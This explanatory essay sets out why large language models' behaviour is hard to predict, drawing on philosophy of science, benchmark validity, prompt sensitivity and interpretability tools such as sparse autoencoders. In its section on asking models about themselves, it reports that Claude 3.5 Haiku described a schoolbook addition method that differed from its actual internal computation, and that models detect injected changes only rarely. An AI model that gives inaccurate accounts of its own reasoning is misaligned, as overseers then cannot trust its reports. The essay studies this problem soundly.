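# Emergent behaviour and limited access as obstacles to predicting large AI models

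## Why does interacting with an AI system not give direct access to how it will behave?

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and automated agents around these models. At least 700 million people use the leading systems each week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anyone can question these systems, researchers can run thousands of test items on them, and a developer can read every number inside its own model. But Bengio and colleagues find that developers still have trouble predicting what their models will be able to do and how they will behave.

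In 2023, Jan Kulveit, Rose Hadshar and colleagues, who work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), gave two reasons why interacting with a system does not directly show how it will behave. People see the system through their own experience, expectations and theories. The system also has emergent complexity, which arises from the interaction of its parts and which people often do not understand. How serious these obstacles are depends a good deal on how a model is made and what happens when someone types a question.

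### From training text to an answer

A language model learns how to answer through training, rather than from rules that someone wrote. Its developers choose an architecture, nearly always a transformer, in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another through connections whose strengths are called weights. During pre-training, a program feeds the network stretches of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It does this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which continues text well but is not yet much of an assistant.

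Post-training turns a model that guesses the next word into an assistant. Developers train the model further on selected examples (fine-tuning) and use reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards outputs that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct. They adjust and test the model repeatedly until they are satisfied with the results. This procedure selects weights by the results they produce and leaves no record of how they produce them. Training also aims at a substitute for what developers want from a product, which is accurate help. As Bengio and colleagues point out, guessing the next word only partly coincides with that goal.

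Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. What changes from one prompt to the next are the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes for that particular input. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace the path step by step. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The layers convert these into lists of numbers, and the list at the last position, call it $h$, serves to score every candidate for the next token. Each token $i$ in the vocabulary has its own stored list of weights $w_i$, and its score is the product $z_i = w_i \cdot h$. A standard formula, the softmax, then converts scores to probabilities:

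$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the "temperature", which the operator sets. Suppose there are only three candidate tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5, the first token's probability rises to about 87 per cent. A component called the decoder draws one token using pseudo-random numbers and adds it to the text, and the computation repeats for the next token.

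The model's output is a probability distribution, and any answer a user reads is one of a very large number of possible continuations. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a continuation of only 20 tokens can take about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish with negligible probability, but a user who has read a hundred answers has still seen only a hundred of the possible continuations.

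Users also rarely interact with a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw this distinction in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*: "Though models may think, only systems behave". In a customer-support agent, for example, the system passes the customer's message and some retrieved documents to the model, treats the model's output as an instruction (such as looking up the order), carries it out, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats the process. One run may begin with a clarifying question and another with an account check, and the two can then lead to different refund decisions. Fixing the random numbers removes one source of such variation, but a database entry or web page can still change between runs.

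### Systems and maps

Kulveit, Hadshar and colleagues imagine a space of every possible intelligent system, from today's chatbots to machines that nobody has designed. Most of these systems cannot be inspected because they do not exist. People have only "maps" of the space, a broad term for ways of thinking about some part of it. A full account of how engineers trained one model is a map of a single point. The theory of evolution covers creatures that evolved. Expected utility theory, the mathematics of an idealised decision-maker, covers some region that may or may not include future AI. A map can be general, precise, accurate or useful for steering towards a good outcome, but improving one of these qualities can mean giving up some of another.

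It is hard to dispute that we lack direct access to systems that do not exist yet. Kulveit and colleagues also make the more contestable claim that access is indirect, in a weaker sense, even to a system that someone is using right now. They name two reasons but offer little argument for either. Suppose, for example, that a chatbot declines to write a poem. One user concludes that the model has an aversion to the subject, while another concludes that a filter outside the model blocked the request. Both read the same words, but they have different maps of the system and so make different forecasts of what will happen if they rephrase.

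In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, Shimi (2022) listed six assumptions that scientists and engineers often make without noticing, and that he thought alignment researchers could not take for granted. One was direct access, the assumption that experiments can reach the phenomenon itself. Researchers who study fluids can experiment on fluids, but Shimi was concerned with machines that could reshape the world to fit a goal, and none existed in 2022. He compared this to geology and archaeology, whose objects of study lie in the past. He also thought researchers could not simply wait for the machines to arrive, because waiting relies on another of the six assumptions, that one can safely try, fail and try again. The Apollo engineers could keep testing parts until they stopped breaking, but there might be no second attempt with a powerful system that had the wrong goal.

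Since then, much of Shimi's obstacle has gone for current systems, because researchers now have plenty to experiment on. Leading models have reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and some developers publish the weights of highly capable models, which lets outsiders study them closely. The obstacle remains for models not yet trained, and outsiders still lack full access to current ones. Bengio and colleagues note that companies usually limit what they disclose about their training data and have internal systems more capable than those they sell. But progress of this kind does not affect the weaker claim of 2023, which concerns the systems researchers already have.

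### Knowing every number

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the best reason to think that the trouble is not just a shortage of data about the system. They describe the study of neural networks as a "strange science" whose object is a deterministic mathematical function from inputs to outputs. Researchers with access to the weights know the whole function, can compute its output for any input, and can change any value in the calculation and watch the effect. A physicist in that position would know every particle and force in the universe and could move atoms at will. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that nobody understands the networks well enough to predict and control them. While physicists start with phenomena and look for the mathematics, these researchers start with the mathematics and have to do experiments to find out how it behaves.

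The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to analyse a computation: what it is for, what algorithm it follows and on what representations, and how the hardware carries it out. For neural networks, the third question has a nearly complete answer (matrix multiplications on accelerator chips), but the other two mostly do not. A person could list every multiplication that a network performs on "37 + 48" without knowing whether it carries digits, looks up a memorised answer, or uses a method that has no name in arithmetic.

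Running a model on a prompt shows what it will do with that exact prompt, provided the sampling is controlled, but people who want forecasts seldom have the exact input. Next week's customers have not written their messages yet, and the web page that an agent will read on Thursday may not exist on Monday. Testing every possible prompt in advance is infeasible, because there are as many possible 20-token prompts as there are continuations of that length, $9.5 \times 10^{93}$. A tester therefore runs a sample and generalises from it, which requires a view about which prompts are alike in the respects that matter, and having the weights does not provide that view.

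Contrary to a common assumption, identical prompts can give different answers even when operators set the temperature to zero, so that the decoder always takes the top-scoring token ("greedy decoding"). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that answers diverged in tests across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (how many requests the machine processes together). Computers round numbers off, and small rounding differences can swap the top two tokens when their scores nearly tie, after which the rest of the answer builds on different text. A more precise number format, with 32 bits per value, brought the variance close to zero. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one case with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A fixed prompt gave a different text from the 58th token onwards when the machine processed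 it in a batch of eight copies, but the same text as before in batches of 32 and 128. This single sweep shows that batch size can change the answer, but not how often it does. Engineers have a known remedy for this problem, but a model whose answers are perfectly repeatable can still be one that nobody understands.

### Opacity that tools can remove, and opacity that they cannot

Philosophers call this condition epistemic opacity. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether and why its result holds. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys had in mind scientific simulations, where the machine performs too many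 operations, too fast, for any person or group to follow.

Zednik (2019), who applied the definition to AI in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, reads "impossible" as a practical matter of limited time, money and computing power. He also stresses that opacity is relative to the observer, so a model may be less opaque to the engineer who trained it than to the customer who uses it. On this reading, the line between temporary ignorance and a human limit can move. Humphreys allowed that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now require simulation, the opacity of those simulations would disappear.

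No human will ever check a language model's arithmetic operation by operation. Software can do this checking for us, but lacking the right concepts is a separate problem. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise temperature or turbulence. Physicists do have the concept of temperature, though, and use it to predict when water will boil without following a single molecule. Our inability to follow every operation therefore prevents prediction only where no such shorter description is available. Whether large networks have one is an open question, and the answer depends on what kind of emergence they exhibit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that they do. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" holds that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks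 generalise, and they acknowledge that this is a conjecture on which their field depends.

Some philosophers have thought that modellers largely create opacity themselves. Newman regarded it as a symptom of poor software engineering, but Durán and Formanek (2019) object in *Grounds for trust* that good engineering practice also produces opacity. Newman's diagnosis looks weaker still for learned systems. The programmer of a climate simulation at least knows which equations went into it, whereas nobody put the equations into a neural network. Even with tidier code, no one could tell how the network represents its subject. Humphreys later introduced the term "representational opacity" for this problem, as *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts.

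An opaque system can still be a source of knowledge. Durán and Formanek defend a form of reliabilism, which holds that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if no one has followed the steps. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that opaque networks have led scientists to well-justified breakthroughs, and that philosophers overlooked this because they examined the network alone and ignored the wider process of discovery. This argument works well when a laboratory can check the network's suggestion before anything depends on it, but it helps less when an AI agent acts before anyone can check, for example by issuing a refund.

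### What there is to predict

"How it will behave" covers at least four different questions, and people often present evidence about one as evidence about another. In the support agent example, the owner may want to know what share of refund requests the agent will handle correctly. A decent sample of past requests gives a fair estimate of this average performance, as long as future requests resemble them. A customer wants to know how the agent will handle her own message. The owner may also want to know what will happen after the refund policy changes, in a language the testers never tried, or with next year's model, but the sample no longer represents these cases. A fourth question is what effects the whole arrangement will have once customers have learnt which phrasings get them refunds and the staff have stopped checking.

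*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses six imaginary self-driving cars to show how poorly an average can predict single cases. All six perform at 62.5 per cent on average. One car's success depends on how winding the road is and another's on how thick the fog is, so their passengers can judge before setting off whether to trust the car. The success of two more depends on both factors together. The success of the last two fits no simple function of bends and fog, so their passengers have little to go on except the average.

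The same paper defines unpredictability as the smallest expected error that any permitted forecaster can achieve:

$$Q = \min_{\hat p \in \mathcal{F}_b} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,S(\hat p(V \mid H),\, v)\,\big]$$

$V$ is whether the outcome is good (for example, correct or safe), $v$ is the value $V$ actually takes, $H$ is everything known up to that point, $S$ is a penalty on bad forecasts, and $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the set of forecasting methods that a budget $b$ of data and computing power allows. The forecaster only has to predict whether an answer will be good, not its exact words. Chance makes some error unavoidable. If a system succeeds at random 70 per cent of the time, the best possible forecast is 70 per cent every time, which still has an average squared error of 0.21. Any further error depends on the forecaster, and a bigger budget or a better method may reduce it.

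The 2023 claim has content if the two obstacles keep forecast errors well above the floor in ways that further observation does not fix. If "indirect" means only that observers bring concepts with them, no evidence could count against the claim, but it would be equally true of reading a thermometer, and people still trust thermometers. Accurate forecasts of average results on familiar tests would not refute the claim, and neither would convincing explanations after the event or successful forecasts for a system that always fails, which anyone can predict perfectly. Serious evidence against it would be forecasts with errors close to the floor, if researchers committed to them beforehand and made them for individual inputs under conditions unlike those of the tests. The appeal to priors and theories would lose much of its force if researchers who disagree about what a model is nonetheless made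 the same forecasts from the same records. The appeal to emergent complexity would lose its force if someone found a few quantities that predict a large network's behaviour, as temperature does for water, and that still predict it after retraining or after a company gives the network tools and puts it to work.

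## How do expectations shape what researchers see when they talk to a model or test it?

Reading a thermometer takes some theory. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature relies on the physics that connects the height of a column of mercury with heat, even if she never thinks about it. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, held that all of physics works this way. The physiologist Claude Bernard had told experimenters to put their theories out of their minds while they recorded the facts. Duhem replied that a physicist could not do that, because without theory nobody could adjust an instrument or say what its reading meant.

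This limits what an experiment can refute. F. E. Neumann, a nineteenth-century physicist, assumed that the vibrations in polarised light run parallel to a particular plane. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, two overlapping beams should produce alternating light and dark bands. When he ran the experiment, he saw no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of its vibrations. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's proposition by tying brightness to potential energy instead. Duhem concluded that a failed prediction shows that something in a group of assumptions is false, but not which one.

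Tests of language models also depend on assumptions that may be false. Suppose a researcher suspects a model is bad at dates. She gives it 200 questions such as "What date falls 45 days after 3 March?", and her scoring program marks 80 of the answers wrong. The model may be bad at dates, or one of her other assumptions could be false: that her wording was clear, that the program accepts "April 17th" as well as "17 April", and that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere.

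Later philosophers argued that theory influences even perception. Hanson (1965), in *Patterns of Discovery*, imagined the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe watching the dawn together. Kepler believed that the earth moved around the sun, and Tycho that the sun moved around the earth. Hanson argued that although the same light reaches their eyes, in one sense they see different things, and that neither first takes in a neutral scene and then interprets it. He also described two microbiologists looking at the same stained slide. One sees an organ of the cell, while the other sees a clot produced by the staining. They disagree about the technique, and looking harder at the slide will not settle it. The two users who disagreed about why a chatbot would not write a poem are in much the same position.

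Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, drew on an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people playing cards, some with the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts. People reported the odd cards as normal and needed repeated exposures to describe them correctly. Kuhn inferred that scientists with rival theories have different visual experiences of the same event. If that were always true and nobody could correct for it, evidence could never settle their disputes.

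### How observations can still refute

The strong conclusion does not follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) recounts a good counterexample from the history of physics. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson wanted to know which elements give off charged particles under radioactive bombardment, so their assistants watched a screen for faint flashes. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes from silicon and several other elements, and Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick then visited Pettersson's laboratory. Without telling the assistants, he switched the equipment back and forth between its normal state and one in which no particle could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both.

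Expectation probably did shape what the assistants reported, but it could not protect the theory, because Chadwick had arranged things so that a true report would differ from the expected one. Both laboratories accepted the result. People can also hold different theories and still record the same observations. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier disagreed completely about what burning was, but when they ran the same test on a gas, they read the same water levels off the tube.

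*Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) separates data, such as individual thermometer readings, from phenomena, such as the fact that lead melts at about 327 °C. Repeated readings of the same sample differ slightly, and no single one need equal the melting point. A theory of molecular structure explains why lead melts where it does, but it could not explain why one reading came out a little high, since that depends on the purity of the sample, the thermometer and when someone noticed the metal melting. Scientists need to establish whether the data are reliable evidence for the phenomenon. Bogen and Woodward thought philosophers had worried instead about whether anyone literally *sees* the phenomenon, which makes no difference to whether the data are reliable evidence for it.

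In *Making contact with observations*, Votsis objects that theories do predict data once one adds suitable auxiliary assumptions, and he uses the melting point of lead as an example. Whether or not he is right, researchers still have to find out what else affects the readings. For lead, they usually take the mean, which works if the small disturbances are independent, similar in size, additive and as likely to push a reading up as down. These assumptions often fail for language models.

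Ian Hacking, in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), stressed what scientists do with their instruments. Biologists trust what a microscope shows partly because they can use it to guide a glass needle into a cell and watch the fluid come out. They also believed that small dark bodies in blood platelets were real because two kinds of microscope that rely on different physics showed them in the same places. It would be a strange coincidence if both had produced the same error. Language model researchers can intervene far more freely than biologists, since they can change one word of a prompt and run it again, though they may not always do so.

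### Holding a conversation

Someone chatting with a model rarely has a control like Chadwick's blocked beam. From the first question, what people think a model is determines what they ask it. Someone who takes it for a search engine asks for facts and learns how often they are right, while someone who takes it for a companion asks how it feels. Kuhn made a similar point about the pendulum. A follower of Aristotle would have timed how long the swinging stone took to come to rest, while Galileo measured the time per swing.

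When researchers talk to a model, their expectations can affect its answers because their words are part of its input. With a pendulum, an observer's theory affects only which measurements they make. A user who types "Why are you afraid of being switched off?" has introduced the idea of fear, which makes a fearful reply likely whatever else is true of the model. Also asking a neutral question and one that assumes the opposite would help separate the effect of the wording from other facts about the model, but it would make the conversation odd.

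Users also do not know how much depends on their choice of words. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a dataset of prompts with slightly altered versions and a task of predicting which versions will get a correct answer. Models can easily reword a prompt, but according to the paper they cannot assess which wording will work best. So a user cannot rely on the model to pick the best wording, and a failed attempt is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

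Expectations also affect which answers people keep. In 1875 the physicist Arthur Worthington began drawing the splashes of falling drops from memory, as neat, symmetrical stars. When he took up photography nearly twenty years later, the splashes turned out to be irregular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he then found irregular ones among his old drawings too, which he had passed over as accidents. Users select results in the same way when they regenerate an answer because it "came out wrong" and save the next one.

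The most familiar expectation is that a program that writes like a person also works like one. This expectation predates modern AI. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that looked for keywords in what people typed and turned their statements into questions. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. ELIZA produced this effect with a few pages of rules and no model of her or of anything else.

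When a person writes fluently, readers can reasonably infer a familiar kind of mind, because everyone who writes a thoughtful letter has a human brain and has lived a human life. The inference is much weaker for a language model, because training rewards it for producing text like the text that people write. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a chatbot apologises warmly for a mistake. If a system with something like regret would do this 95 per cent of the time, and a system without it would do so 90 per cent of the time, the apology multiplies the odds of regret by only 1.06. The apology does not support the view that the system feels nothing, either.

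Treating a chatbot as a person can still be a sensible way to predict its next reply. A model that has learnt from human conversation will often continue as a human would, so a user who expects a polite answer to a polite question will usually get one. But this habit misleads people when they judge what the model can do, because abilities that go together in people need not go together in a model.

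### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured this kind of inference. They use the term "human generalization function" for how likely people think a model is to get one question right, given that it got another right or wrong. Survey respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and gave a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections, MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which is meant to be difficult for language models. The researchers gathered 18,972 of these judgements without naming any model to the respondents.

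For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. In later rounds, the researchers therefore favoured pairs that were more likely to produce a change, so changes of mind after a single answer are more common in the raw data than they would be with random pairs.

People's changes of mind followed a pattern. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the earlier responses and used it to predict which of 492 new pairs had changed people's estimates. Given one pair that had changed estimates and one that had not, BERT ranked them correctly 81 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right scored 60 per cent. BERT's predictions also suggested that people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average predicted chances of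 46 and 32 per cent.

If a model answers an easy question about colour correctly, for example, people hardly change their expectations for a hard chemistry question, but they are more likely to revise them if it gets the easy question wrong. They seem to reason that anyone who cannot answer the easy question will not answer the hard one, which is sensible with people but less so with a system that can fail the easy question and pass the hard one. Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity but then got basic arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of which football player was in which position in one puzzle but failed a nearly identical one. In both cases, respondents who had seen the correct answer raised their expectations for the question that the model failed.

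Wrong expectations can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and a second that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second is at least as good on every question. Suppose the owner of the first correctly sends it only arithmetic, while the owner of the second sees it do some impressive calculus and sends it 100 questions of each of the three types. The first model gets everything right, and the second gets a third of its questions wrong.

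To see how real models compare, Vafa and colleagues scored people's expectations against the models' actual answers:

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, $b$ is the person's confidence that it will, and $\alpha$ is the weight of a mistake relative to a correct answer. A person should use the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 50 per cent when $\alpha$ is 1 and 99 per cent when $\alpha$ is 99, as it might be for medical advice. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. At the 50 per cent threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, at 0.569, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B had the worst, at 0.466. At the 99 per cent threshold, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, at 0.392 compared with 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

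The reversal is small. At the strict threshold, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong, so a score of about 0.38 means people had, on average, a little over 60 per cent confidence in wrong answers. This confidence barely differed between the weakest and strongest models. The claim that more capable models mislead people *more* depends on a gap of roughly one percentage point, measured on 500 sampled pairs of questions using BERT's estimates of confidence instead of real people's. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier. Vafa and colleagues expect the function to change as people get used to language models, and it may differ a good deal from one person to another. Their survey covered only what people infer from a single answer, whereas someone who uses a model every day has seen many.

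### What a test score measures

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring them, removes much of this guesswork. Two researchers who disagree about what a model is can still agree that it answered 812 of 1,000 questions correctly, but they may disagree about what that score means. Someone chose the questions because they seemed to measure reasoning, medical knowledge or honesty, and that choice depends on a theory of what those things are.

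Psychologists have long faced this problem because they can't measure personality directly. They ask whether a test has *construct validity*, meaning that it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) applied this idea to AI benchmarks. A test should look like a reasonable measure of the quality, cover all of its important aspects, and give results that agree with similar tests but not with unrelated ones. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, and found that only about 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Without these, a reader who expects the newer model to be better can easily treat a two-point lead as proof.

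*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats agreement between tests as something one can calculate. In the simplest version, a model's score on test $i$ depends on an unseen capability $c$ and on an error that belongs to that test alone:

$$x_i = \lambda_i c + \varepsilon_i$$

The number $\lambda_i$ is how strongly test $i$ reflects the capability. If the scores and the capability are on a standard scale and the errors are unrelated, two tests should correlate at $\lambda_1\lambda_2$. For example, two mathematics tests with values of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If they don't, at least one is measuring something else. If they correlate as strongly with a test of Japanese literature as with each other, they may be measuring something broader than mathematics.

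The second check is hard to pass with language models. Larger models with more training tend to do better at nearly everything, so scores on tests of quite different abilities rise together. A researcher who expects to find "mathematical reasoning" can find that five mathematics benchmarks correlate well, even though they measure little besides the models' size. She would need models of similar size with different strengths to distinguish mathematical reasoning from the effect of size.

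### A dispute about formatting

A model's test score can depend heavily on how a question is laid out, even when its meaning stays the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between a question and its answer. When they gave LLaMA-2-13B prompts containing a few worked examples, its accuracy differed by as much as 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats. That figure is the extreme case, but the sensitivity persisted in larger models, with more worked examples, and in models trained to follow instructions.

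If every question in a test uses the same format, the format biases the result in one direction, and adding another 10,000 questions doesn't cancel the bias. Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another. A researcher who compares two models in a single format may therefore be measuring which one the format favours. If she chose that format while working with one of the two, as people naturally do, her habits have affected the score.

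But a low score under a strange format has several possible causes. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua and colleagues suspected the scoring. They tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Common scoring methods look for an exact string of text or compare the probabilities the model gives to a fixed list of answers, and both can mark down a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. When the researchers had another language model judge the answers, the scores varied much less between templates and the models' rankings became more consistent. They concluded that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording came from the scoring.

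Hua and colleagues defended the models by changing the measure of a correct answer, much as Poincaré saved Neumann's proposition by changing the measure of brightness. With the models, though, a person can check independently by reading a sample of the disputed answers to see whether they are right. The new judge needs the same check, since it is also a language model and could be too lenient or favour certain phrasings.

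The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Sclar and colleagues tested openly available models from 2023, and some newer models may be less sensitive to formatting. Better scoring also can't explain cases where a change of spacing leads a model to a different and wrong answer. But Hua and colleagues do show that nobody should quote the 76 points as a fact about language models in general. Anyone running a test today can easily guard against these problems by using several formats, reporting the spread as well as the average, and reading some of the answers marked wrong.

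### Asking the model about itself

Asking a model how it works may not avoid these difficulties. A person's account of how they solved a problem is imperfect but usually useful. But Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has asked whether a model's written reasoning shows the steps it actually took or is sometimes a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached.

Addition is a good test case because everyone knows how it is supposed to be done. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, computes 36 + 59. They found two main parallel routes. One estimates that the answer is somewhere in the low nineties. The other deals only with the final digits and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results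 gives 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the researchers had found a different one inside the model. Anthropic plausibly suggests that the model learnt to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding during training. The training did not require its explanation to match its method.

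Someone who believed the explanation would expect mistakes mainly in sums that involve carrying, while someone who knew about the two routes would look for them in sums where the rough estimate is out by more than five, because the number closest to the estimate with the correct final digit is then the wrong answer. The finding is limited to one small model and short sums done without written working, and it depends on assumptions built into the tracing tool. A model that writes out the carrying line by line before it answers may well use what it has written.

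One wrong explanation does not show that a model's reports about itself are never accurate. To test their accuracy, researchers need to know the right answer in advance, and they now have a way to do so. They first record how a model's activations change when a concept is present, for example when text is in capital letters. They then add that pattern to the model's activations while it is processing something unrelated, and ask whether it detects an "injected thought". In other trials they add nothing. This is essentially Chadwick's trick with the screen, since the experimenter knows which trials have an injection and can count the false alarms.

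*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude models can sometimes pass this test. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly connected it with capital letters. It did so immediately, before the injection had produced any odd text that could have shown it something was wrong. With the best settings, the success rate was about 20 per cent, and false alarms on the empty trials were very rare.

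This counts against the view that everything a model outputs about its own state is imitation, but the model still missed the injection about four times out of five. If half of the trials contain an injection and the model never gives a false alarm, a "yes" proves that there was an injection, while a "no" only lowers the probability of one from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent. A developer who relied on a model to report unwanted changes to itself would therefore learn very little when it reported none.

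Even the successful answers contain more than the experiment supports. Opus 4.1 described the injected concept as overly intense and standing out unnaturally, and the paper warns that these details may be embellishments encouraged by the prompt. In a version of the prompt printed in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the model is told that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its "mind", and that this will happen on half of the trials. A model that talks about noticing thoughts is using the vocabulary it was given. The control trials show whether the model can detect a change inside it, but not whether "noticing a thought" is a good description of what happened.

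Most questions people ask a model about itself have no known answer to check the reply against, but the reply can still serve as a hypothesis. If an AI customer-support agent refuses a refund and gives a missing receipt as the reason, its owner can add a receipt, change nothing else, and run the request again twenty times. If the refusals continue, the missing receipt was not the deciding factor.

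## Does looking inside the network remove the influence of prior theory?

A researcher who distrusts a model's account of itself can study its activations instead, as the Anthropic team did when it traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. This approach, called mechanistic interpretability, explains what a network does by the steps it carries out internally. Every method of turning activations into a statement such as "this part responds to legal language" makes assumptions about what the network contains. The raw data look free of opinion, since two laboratories that run the same model on the same prompt will record practically the same numbers, but a small language model produces thousands of these numbers for every word, and people can't understand them without such a method.

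Looking inside the network does not remove the influence of prior theory, but it gives researchers many more ways to catch a wrong theory. They have used these checks to expose some serious errors in their own methods.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, the *superposition hypothesis*, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, and letting these patterns overlap. The overlap causes little interference if only a few features are present at once.

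A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating the overlapping patterns. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list of coefficients $z$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up directions $d_j$ from a learned dictionary, each multiplied by its coefficient:

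$$\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each list of 2,304 activations had a dictionary of 73,728 directions, of which the autoencoder used between 80 and 320 at a time, depending on the setting. The standard training procedure adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make this loss as small as possible:

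$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\,\big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the coefficients' sizes multiplied by $\lambda$, a number the researcher chooses.

Suppose a network has only two neurons, with activations of 3 and 4, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations perfectly with 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third. The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the penalty is $7\lambda$ for the pair and $5\lambda$ for the single direction, so the autoencoder uses the single direction. If the rest of the network uses the two neurons as separate variables, that description is wrong, and the mistake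 can't be detected from the reconstruction error.

The penalty also shrinks the coefficients. With $\lambda$ at 1, the sum of the error and the penalty is lowest when the third direction's coefficient is 4.5 instead of 5, because the reduction lowers the penalty more than it raises the error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large review of the field, describes several designs that avoid this shrinkage. One of them, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients.

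The directions in the dictionary come without labels. To label a direction, software collects the passages of text on which it has its largest coefficients, and a person or another language model describes what the passages have in common. In early work, researchers found directions for DNA sequences and legal terminology this way. Researchers later applied the method to commercial models such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

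### What the tool assumes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanations of networks are theory-laden, just as philosophers have said of observations in general. They use the sparse autoencoder as an example. Although nobody specifies which features it should look for, they argue that its design builds in a theory.

The autoencoder's decoder can only add directions together, so using it to find features assumes that they are linear. If a network arranged the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, the autoencoder could return seven separate directions without showing that the days form a circle. Barez and colleagues regard linearity as a useful approximation that holds only in some settings.

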